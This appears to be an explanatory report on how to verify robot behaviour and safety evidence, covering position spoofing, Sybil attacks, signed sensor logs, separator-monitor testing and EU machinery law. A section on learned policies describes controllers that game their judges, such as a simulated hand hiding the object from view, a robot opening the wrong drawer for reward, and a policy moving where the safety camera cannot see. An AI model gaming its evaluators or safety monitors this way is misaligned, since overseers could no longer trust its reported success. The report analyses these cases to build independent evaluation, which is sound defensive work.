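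If the robot is 22 metres from a station but claims to be 17 metres away, its answer would have to arrive 33 nanoseconds sooner than light allows. In the scheme Čapkun and Hubaux propose, a central computer finds the position that best fits all the measured distances. It accepts that position only if the point lies inside a triangle of stations and agrees with every distance to within the expected error. Checking a drone's position takes at least four stations, which must enclose the drone in a pyramid, so at least one has to be as high as the drone.

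This works against a single device that reports a false position, but not against several that cooperate. In *Position Based Cryptography*, Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) proved that, under standard assumptions, no method of this kind can be secure against such a group. Devices placed around the claimed position can share what they receive and together send every station a correct answer on time, even though none of them is there.

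Quantum signals can't in general be copied, which makes it harder to fake a position. Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, verified a device's position between two stations 2 kilometres apart to better than 75 metres. An error of 75 metres corresponds to 250 nanoseconds of extra delay, and a memory lookup of 117 nanoseconds accounted for nearly half of that. This method could show that a device is on a particular site, but it is far too coarse to locate a robot inside a building. However, *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (2026) notes that any such protocol fails if the cheating devices share enough entanglement, a quantum link they would have to set up beforehand.

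Simpler measures are more useful for a warehouse. The robot can carry a sealed radio module that both holds the key and gives the timed answers, because an operator can't put one module in several places at once. A camera at the claimed spot can show whether a robot is there.

### One robot posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one robot in a team that coordinates by radio poses as additional robots that don't exist. If delivery drones fly to the positions clients report, one robot that reports six false clients can waste most of the drones' time. Giving every robot a secret key would help, but keys are hard to manage when robots constantly join and leave.

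*Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) uses the direction of radio signals to detect false clients. A drone with an ordinary Wi-Fi card and two antennas makes small movements, such as turning on the spot, and combines the readings as if it had a large antenna array. This shows how strongly each client's signal arrives from each direction, including reflections from walls. Two clients with the same pattern are probably one transmitter. The drone also checks whether the signal comes from the direction of the client's reported position. It combines both tests into a confidence score between 0 and 1 and treats a client that scores below 0.5 as false.

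They tested this with flying drones and up to ten ground robots in a room with walls and obstacles, and compared it with an older method that uses only signal strength:

| Dishonest robot | False clients found, by direction | Honest clients flagged, by direction | False clients found, by strength | Honest clients flagged, by strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
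| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varying its transmission power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

In a delivery test with two real clients and six false ones, a drone that accepted every report flew 41.8 metres on average. With the direction method it flew 12.1 metres, close to the 10.9 metres needed to serve only the real clients.

Reflections help because they make each position's pattern more distinctive. In a chamber that absorbed reflections, an honest robot exactly in line with a dishonest one had nearly the same pattern, and the honest robot's score fell well below 1. An angle of three degrees between them was enough to tell them apart. Conditions for a drone outdoors, with few surfaces nearby, are more like those in the chamber than those in the room.

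The false alarms would also matter in a large fleet, since a rate of 3 to 6 percent would wrongly exclude three to six of every 100 honest robots. Where the task allows it, Gil and colleagues use the score as a weight, so a suspect client gets less attention but isn't ignored.

The method assumes that each dishonest robot has one antenna. *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* (2020) considers a harder case, in which several dishonest robots share a set of false identities, so one identity can come from several places. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) notes that any guarantee based on radio signals is only probabilistic, because noise always distorts the signals. It proposes using digital signatures against robots that copy an existing member's identity. All the copies carry the same signature, so the network can treat them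 as one source.

### Policies that learn to look successful

A learned controller can produce misleading evidence even if nobody intends it to. Many developers train these controllers by trial and error, with a person or a neural network scoring each attempt from camera images. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that only makes the task look done.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from work with DeepMind. People trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by watching pairs of short clips and choosing the one that looked closer to the goal. The robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which viewers mistook for a grasp. One camera gives little information about depth, so they couldn't see the gap between the hand and the object. The developers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the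 scene, which helped people judge depth.

Neural networks that judge images have the same weakness. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained solely on scores from a vision-language model earned more and more reward without completing the task, because the model often reported success too early. A developer who measured whether the task was actually completed would notice this quickly.

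Cheating is harder to catch when a policy is also improving at the task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used scores from a judge called Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. After training, the robot opened the correct drawer more often, but also the wrong one. When the researchers instead trained the same policy on the simulator's exact record of the drawers, successes rose by 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by less than 2.

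Robometer, which judged the robot's attempts, scored a random success higher than a random failure 85 percent of the time. But in most of the failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

The mathematics of training explains why both outcomes grew. If training may change the policy only gradually, the ideal result multiplies the probability of each attempt by

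e^(score / β)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger training. When training is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all the attempts it can replace. The wrong drawer doesn't have to score higher than the right one. It only has to score higher than doing very little.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. It gives every attempt of one kind the same average score and sets β to 0.5, which roughly matches the strength of the actual training:

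| Outcome | Average score | Before training | Calculated | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drawer | 0.64 | 17% | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% | 48% |

The problem also appeared on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. Policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of trials, up from 8.3 percent for the original policy. The success rate also rose, from 10.8 to 17.5 percent, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have missed the problem.

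This explanation also leads to a test that developers can do before training. A developer runs the untrained policy repeatedly, has someone label the outcomes, and checks whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it competes with. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 runs for this, compared with 5,040 for one round of training. The test correctly predicted the result in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. However, a person can only label a kind of failure they have already thought of.

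### Choosing evidence that is harder to fake

A second camera at the side would have shown the gap between the object and the hand that only appeared to grasp it. The measured benefit of a second view is modest, however. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) estimates how far a task has progressed, using a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist. On three tasks with a real Franka arm, scoring each view separately and averaging the scores gave an average error of 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than a single camera. Processing the two views together cut the error to 0.081. These tests used recorded demonstrations, so they don't show how accurate *AnyviewMeter* would be with a policy trained to maximise its score.

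In the drawer problem, Robometer recognised that the robot was opening a drawer but didn't reliably connect the instruction to the right one. More cameras wouldn't have helped, because the wrong drawer was in plain view. Luo and colleagues addressed this for training in simulation. After each attempt, software puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started and redraws the images for Robometer to score, so opening the wrong drawer earns a low score. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials and still succeeded in 18.3 percent. But the method needs a simulator that can move objects back, so a robot that learns entirely in the real world can't use it.

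The simplest remedy is often to measure a different physical quantity. If a 300-gram cup stands on a scale, lifting it reduces the reading by about 3 newtons, while holding a hand in front of the camera does not affect the reading. A position sensor on each drawer would show which one moved, regardless of how the scene looked.

A policy can also learn to produce the right reading on a scale without doing the task. If the reward depends only on a drop in the reading, knocking the cup off the scale and onto the floor earns the same reward as lifting it. Adding a force sensor in the robot's wrist would rule that out, because the sensor would have to register the cup's weight. But each added measurement rules out only the shortcuts the designer has thought of.

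Developers need an evaluator that plays no part in training. In their survey of self-improving robots, *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) call for an independent evaluator that the learning system cannot read, train on or modify. They warn that a system that judges its own changes could learn to meet its own standard without improving.

A team can easily break this separation by accident if it keeps retraining a policy until it passes the independent test, because the test then becomes part of the training. Each new attempt gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck, as with repeated proposals to a runtime gate. The team can limit this by keeping some test tasks unused until the final decision.

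Safety monitors need the same care. Suppose developers penalise a policy whenever a ceiling camera detects the arm too close to a person. The policy can avoid the penalty by staying away from people, or by moving where a stack of pallets blocks the camera's view. Training rewards both equally, so the policy may learn to move into situations where the camera is least reliable. Developers who use such penalties should base them on a different sensor from the one that will stop the robot in service.

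### What a signed sensor record proves

After an accident, the parties may disagree about what the sensors recorded. Digital signatures can settle part of the dispute. The sensor uses its secret key to calculate a code from each record, and anyone with the sensor's public key can check that the code matches the record. If someone later changes a distance from 0.8 to 1.8 metres, the check fails.

A valid signature shows that the record came from a device with that key and that nobody has altered it since. If each record also includes a sequence number, a missing record leaves a visible gap. Sending copies to an outside party as the records are made prevents anyone from removing the last few minutes without being noticed. A time stamp shows only what the sensor's clock read, so it is better to have an outside time service sign the records as well, which proves they existed by a certain time.

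A valid signature does not show that a sensor's measurement is correct. As Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2023) write in *How Physicality Enables Trust*, "authentication does not equal trustworthiness". A camera will sign an image taken through a dirty lens, and a scanner whose mount has slipped will sign distances that are all 20 centimetres too long. An attacker may also have the secret key. Čapkun and Hubaux assume that a compromised device can still prove its identity, because whoever controls it also has its keys.

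It also matters which part of the system signs the data. If the camera signs its images but a separate computer calculates the distance to the nearest person, the camera's signature does not authenticate the calculated distance. Keeping the signed images lets another party repeat the calculation with different software.

A site can test some of what the signature doesn't prove. For example, an insurer could switch a lamp in the robot cell on and off at random times and check that the signed images show the same pattern. A match would show that the camera was live and pointed at the cell, because nobody could have recorded the pattern in advance. The insurer would still need a separate test of whether the software can find a worker crouching in the corner.

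An oracle, the source whose reports the parties have agreed to accept, has the same limits. Using several sources helps if their errors are independent. If three systems measure a distance as 0.8, 0.9 and 4.0 metres and the parties accept the middle value, the bad reading does no harm. But if two of the systems use the same wrong registration, the middle value can also be wrong. And if a pallet hides a worker from all three, the signed, unaltered record will wrongly show that nobody was there.

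## Testing the checker before relying on it

Before a site relies on cameras or a lidar to stop its robot, someone has to send a dummy toward the moving arm many times and measure whether the arm stops in time. The result covers only what the tester tried, so the tester first writes down the claim to be tested, which for a separation monitor might be "the arm stops at least 40 centimetres from anyone who approaches at up to 1.6 metres per second". The tester then lists the conditions in which the claim has to hold, including the robot's speeds, loads and tools, the lighting on each shift, dust, and the pallets that can block the view.

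### Planning the test

A third instrument has to measure the test outcome, because the checker's own distance readings include its errors. This instrument should share nothing with the robot or the checker, and its error should be a small fraction of the margin under test. The reference cameras in NIST's trials were off by up to 5.3 centimetres, which is enough to make a narrow failure look like a pass.

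The tester varies the speed and direction of approach, since a sensor that reliably detects someone walking quickly toward it may lose track of a person who approaches slowly from the side. The tester then deliberately causes faults by covering a lens, shining a lamp into the camera, unplugging a cable, overloading the computer, or replaying an old image so that the video keeps streaming but never changes. For each fault, the tester measures how long the robot takes to reach a safe state. The replayed image is an especially good test because messages keep arriving on time and only their content is wrong.

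Three tools, four robot speeds, four walking speeds, five directions and three kinds of lighting make 720 combinations. Ten runs of each, at two minutes a run, would take 240 hours, or 30 eight-hour shifts. Most sites will have to use their risk assessment to pick out the cases in which a late stop would hurt someone.

### A high-speed camera as referee

COVR, an EU-funded project on the safety of robots that share space with people, published a procedure for this kind of test. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* (2021) deals with a robot arm and a 3D lidar whose software slows or stops the arm as a person approaches. Staff mark the floor with a grid of dots 5 centimetres apart and hang a camera above it that takes at least 100 pictures a second. A mannequin on a wheeled platform stands in for the person. Each run goes as follows:

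1. Staff move the arm to the start of its path and switch on the overhead camera, the lidar system and the robot.
2. The arm moves toward the dummy at a set speed while staff push the dummy toward the arm, at anything from about 0.2 to 1.6 metres per second.
3. The dummy keeps its speed until the arm has stopped.
4. In the first picture after the stop, staff count the dots between the closest parts of the arm and the dummy and convert the count into a distance.
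5. The run passes if this distance is greater than C + Zd + Zr.

These are the last three terms of the separation formula, for reach and for the two position errors. The other terms cover movement, and those for the robot's movement no longer apply once it stands still. In COVR's example the sum is 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.0001 metres, or just over 40 centimetres.

The dots lie on the floor, farther from the camera than the arm is, so the count exaggerates the gap. For a camera at height H and an arm and dummy at height h,

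true distance = distance on the floor × (H − h) / H

With the camera at 3 metres and the arm at 1 metre, a true gap of 30 centimetres covers 45 centimetres of the grid. A tester who forgot to correct for height would pass a run that should have failed. The correction works only if the nearest parts of the arm and the dummy are at about the same height, so the tester has to arrange the runs that way.

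COVR's example results show why the worst run matters more than the average. With the arm moving at 1.2 metres per second and the dummy at 1.6, the gap after the stop ranged from 35 to 51 centimetres over ten runs. The mean of 41.2 centimetres would pass, but four runs failed, and the protocol requires all ten to pass. When both speeds were 0.2 metres per second, every run passed.

The example's report form lists slow scanning and a long stopping time as the causes. But the arm took at most 0.50 seconds to stop, and the formula had allowed 0.512, so braking alone can't explain the failures. In one failed run, the arm stopped in 0.46 seconds and the gap was 36 centimetres, which means that either sensing and processing took about 55 milliseconds longer than the 0.4 seconds allowed, or staff pushed the dummy at nearly 1.8 metres per second. COVR acknowledges that an exact speed is hard to achieve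 by hand. The overhead video also shows the dummy's speed, so a tester should use it to check which explanation is right before changing anything.

The example is lenient in setting the robot's position error at only 0.1 millimetres. With a more realistic error of one centimetre, a fifth run would fail.

The protocol also lists approaches that should defeat the sensor. If the lidar is behind the person's back, the body hides an arm stretched out toward the robot. A hand can be 70 centimetres in front of the torso, so a robot that stops 40 centimetres from the torso has already hit the hand. COVR also expects failure when a person walks past and reaches out with the hidden arm, unless the allowance for reach is much larger. A stick carried in front of the body may pass between the laser beams, and detection depends partly on chance, so this case needs more than ten runs.

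COVR described the protocol as still undergoing community testing, and StandICT.eu, a catalogue of standards work, lists it as under development. The protocol also predates the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. It is a good template, but a site that follows it still has to show its compliance with the current standard.

### How much a clean record proves

Ten passes out of ten are weak evidence. A system that fails one approach in ten will still pass all ten runs 35 percent of the time. To find what a clean record rules out, take the failure probability p at which n passes in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

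(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

With 95 percent confidence, the true failure probability is below that value:

| Trials without a failure | Failure probability is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

At one approach a minute, 3,000 trials take 50 hours, which is feasible. But a 0.1 percent miss rate is poor for a safety function. If people approach the robot ten times an hour, that rate allows one missed person every 100 hours.

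Performance level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. For a constant failure rate λ, the probability of getting through T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), and setting this to 5 percent gives

T = 3 / λ = 3 / 10⁻⁶ = 3,000,000 hours

That is 342 years on one robot, or about three and a half years on 100 robots running day and night. One dangerous failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

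These figures also assume that the trials resemble real use. Suppose one approach in 100 is by someone crouching, and the detector misses everyone who crouches. Then 3,000 trials with an upright dummy will not reveal the fault, and the true failure probability will be 1 percent, ten times the bound they suggest. More trials with the same dummy won't help, so for a fixed budget it is usually better to run fewer repeats in more varied conditions and to report the results for the hard conditions separately.

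### What standards use in place of millions of hours

Safety standards get around the sample-size problem by building up the failure rate from parts that engineers can test quickly. ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of a machine's control system. Take a contactor that cuts power to the arm. Its manufacturer can switch a batch of them on and off once a second and count how many operations it takes for 10 percent to fail dangerously. If the answer is 1.3 million, the test takes about 15 days. A robot that stops 30 times an hour for 4,000 hours a year uses the contactor 120,000 times a year, and the standard estimates the mean time to a dangerous failure as

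1,300,000 / (0.1 × 120,000) ≈ 108 years

which is close to one failure in a million hours.

Diagnostics further reduce the rate of dangerous failures. If a channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, but self-tests find 99 percent of those failures and stop the robot before anyone needs protection, the remaining rate is one in ten million hours. The standard also sets rules on structure and includes a checklist of measures against common-cause failures.

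Component data can't account for design mistakes, so IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, also regulates how developers work. They have to write down every safety requirement, trace it to the code and to a test, and have other people review the result. The standard's safety integrity level 2 covers the same range of hourly failure rates as performance level d.

Neither approach shows whether a working sensor can detect a person's leg. For light curtains, laser scanners and some camera devices, IEC 61496 sets out tests with standard objects and interference such as stray light. IEC TS 62998 extends the idea to newer types of sensor and combinations of them. The supplier has to define the conditions in which the sensor will detect people and justify its detection performance in those conditions.

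Neural networks fit this scheme badly. When a network misses a crouching worker, no part has broken, so there is no component failure rate to look up. Self-tests find nothing, because the processor has run the network correctly. A second channel running the same network will miss the same person. As with a learned controller, developers can't trace a requirement to particular lines of code. The standard test object, a black cylinder, is also a problem, because a network trained to find people may correctly ignore it.

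The remaining test uses images of people, and the 3/n rule applies again. Recorded images make large samples easier to collect, but a million frames from one camera on one afternoon contain far fewer than a million independent trials. IBF Solutions points to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, as a first basis for this kind of work. A technical report offers guidance but sets no requirements, so a product can't be certified against it as a scanner can be against IEC 61496. For now, the engineering case is stronger for a network that can only add stops to those a conventional safety sensor triggers.

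### Keeping the result valid

A test result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. If a forklift later knocks a camera and turns it by one degree, a person five metres away will appear almost 9 centimetres from their true position. That is nearly all of the 10 centimetres that COVR's example allows for error in the person's position. The picture stays sharp and bright, so an image-quality monitor may not detect the shift.

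Markers fixed to walls or pillars reveal when a camera has turned. In an image 2,048 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a one-degree turn shifts each marker by about 30 pixels, which software can easily detect. When software detects a shift, the system should treat the camera as invalid until a technician has registered it again, checked it against surveyed points that the registration didn't use, and repeated some of the approaches with the dummy.

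Worn brakes lengthen the stop without affecting any sensor. If an arm moving at 1 metre per second slows at 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, it travels only 2.5 centimetres farther, but a person walking toward it comes another 8 centimetres closer in the extra time. The motors often do the slowing in everyday stops and the brakes only hold the arm afterwards, so wear may go unnoticed through thousands of stops. A periodic test therefore has to cut the power while the arm is moving at a known speed and load, and measure the stop with an outside camera. These stops strain the gears, so a site should follow the manufacturer's limits on how often to do them. Between tests, the motors can push gently against the closed brakes to check that they hold.

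A software update can change both what the system detects and how long detection takes. If the network is retrained, the old version's 3,000 clean trials no longer support the 0.1 percent bound. Developers can replay stored recordings through the new version, including those of every person the old one missed, and compare the results overnight. But a replay doesn't test the link to the brakes. An update that changes the message format could leave detection intact but stop the alarms from reaching the robot, as could happen with NVIDIA's sample software. Every update therefore needs at least a few live stops, with the total delay measured again.

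### Who may vouch for the result

The integrator is usually best placed to run the tests, because the real delays, blocked views and stopping distances exist only in the finished cell. But it also has a reason to pass the cell, because it wants to hand it over and get paid. A supplier's laboratory can test a sensor for thousands of hours, but it doesn't know what will block the sensor's view at the customer's site, such as stacked pallets. An outside laboratory has less reason to favour the integrator or the supplier. If the laboratory is accredited, a national body has checked its competence, but only for the tasks in its published scope, so a buyer should read that scope. Regulators seldom test a robot cell before it starts work. In the EU they mostly act afterwards, by demanding records or taking unsafe products off the market.

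An inspection body examines a design, product or installation and reports what it found. A certification body formally states that a product meets a standard, after someone who took no part in the evaluation has reviewed the evidence. It often continues to check production afterwards.

Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's inspection lab will check the safety software, AI components and cybersecurity of Agility's humanoid Digit against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 before an outside firm does the final certification.

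The inspection is valuable because few people know the weak points of NVIDIA's computers as well as NVIDIA does. But NVIDIA writes that the lab "independently reviews integrated Halos systems", which overstates the independence of a second-party body that reviews systems built on its owner's products. A buyer who sees "accredited" in a brochure should ask who issued the certificate and which product, version and configuration it covers, since a certificate for a computer doesn't cover the cameras connected to it.

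### What EU law requires from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but a notified body must assess components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, as well as machines that have such systems built in. Annex I lists both. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products.

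| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Conventional device that detects people, such as a laser scanner | The manufacturer, if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Self-evolving safety component sold separately, such as a learned person detector that stops robots | A notified body |
| Robot with such a system built in | A notified body, for that system only |
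| Robot with a learned controller whose safety functions are all conventional | The manufacturer, unless the machine falls into another listed category |

Manufacturers have engineering reasons to keep machine learning out of the safety functions, and the last row adds a legal one. The rule also applies to a factory that builds a learned safety system for itself, because the regulation counts firms that make machinery for their own use as manufacturers.

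The notified body can examine a sample of the product, approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system, or verify a single unit. It must not design, manufacture, supply or use what it assesses, or offer consultancy that conflicts with its independence. NVIDIA's lab could therefore hardly act as the notified body for systems built on NVIDIA's safety computer.

Whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory is disputed. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that most machine-learning systems run with fixed parameters once in use, but argues that the regulation is concerned with what a system can do and not only with when it learns. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* concludes that pre-trained models that adapt their behaviour during operation may be covered. Testing companies get more work from a broad reading like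 this one. Still, a manufacturer who plans for a notified body and turns out not to need one loses less than a manufacturer who needs one and hasn't planned for it.

The regulation's safety requirements also cover much of this work. Users must be able to test safety functions where applicable, and the manufacturer must supply the special equipment they need. The instructions must state how often to inspect the machine, which parts wear out and when to replace them. Machines must log new versions of safety software, and the log must cover five years after each upload. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside their defined task and movement space, and their software-based safety systems must keep data on safety decisions for a year. These logs exist only to show compliance when an authority asks, so an insurer who wants data after an accident should secure access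 by contract.

Updates can also have legal consequences. A user's change to a machine legally counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it creates a new hazard or raises a risk, so that the machine needs new protective devices and a modified safety control system. The user then takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected parts. Loading a different person-detection network could be a substantial modification, depending on what else has to change.

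Industry groups tried to delay the rules on learned components by at least two years. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, they argued that the meaning of the two categories was still unclear, and European trade unions opposed the delay. By March 2026 the groups had dropped the request without giving a reason. Minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, confirm that these products require a notified body. They also record that about 670 existing standards were under review for use with the new law and that guidance on AI was still pending.

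A late amendment changed how the AI requirements will reach machine builders. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, largely exempts machinery from the direct requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, gives vision systems that detect people as an example of the AI concerned and still gives January 2027 as the Machinery Regulation's starting date.

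Notified bodies may have to assess learned safety components under general safety requirements for up to 18 months before the detailed AI requirements apply. Manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act once they exist. Until then, much will depend on the manufacturer's own test records and on whether the notified body's staff know enough about neural networks to ask for a test with a crouching worker.
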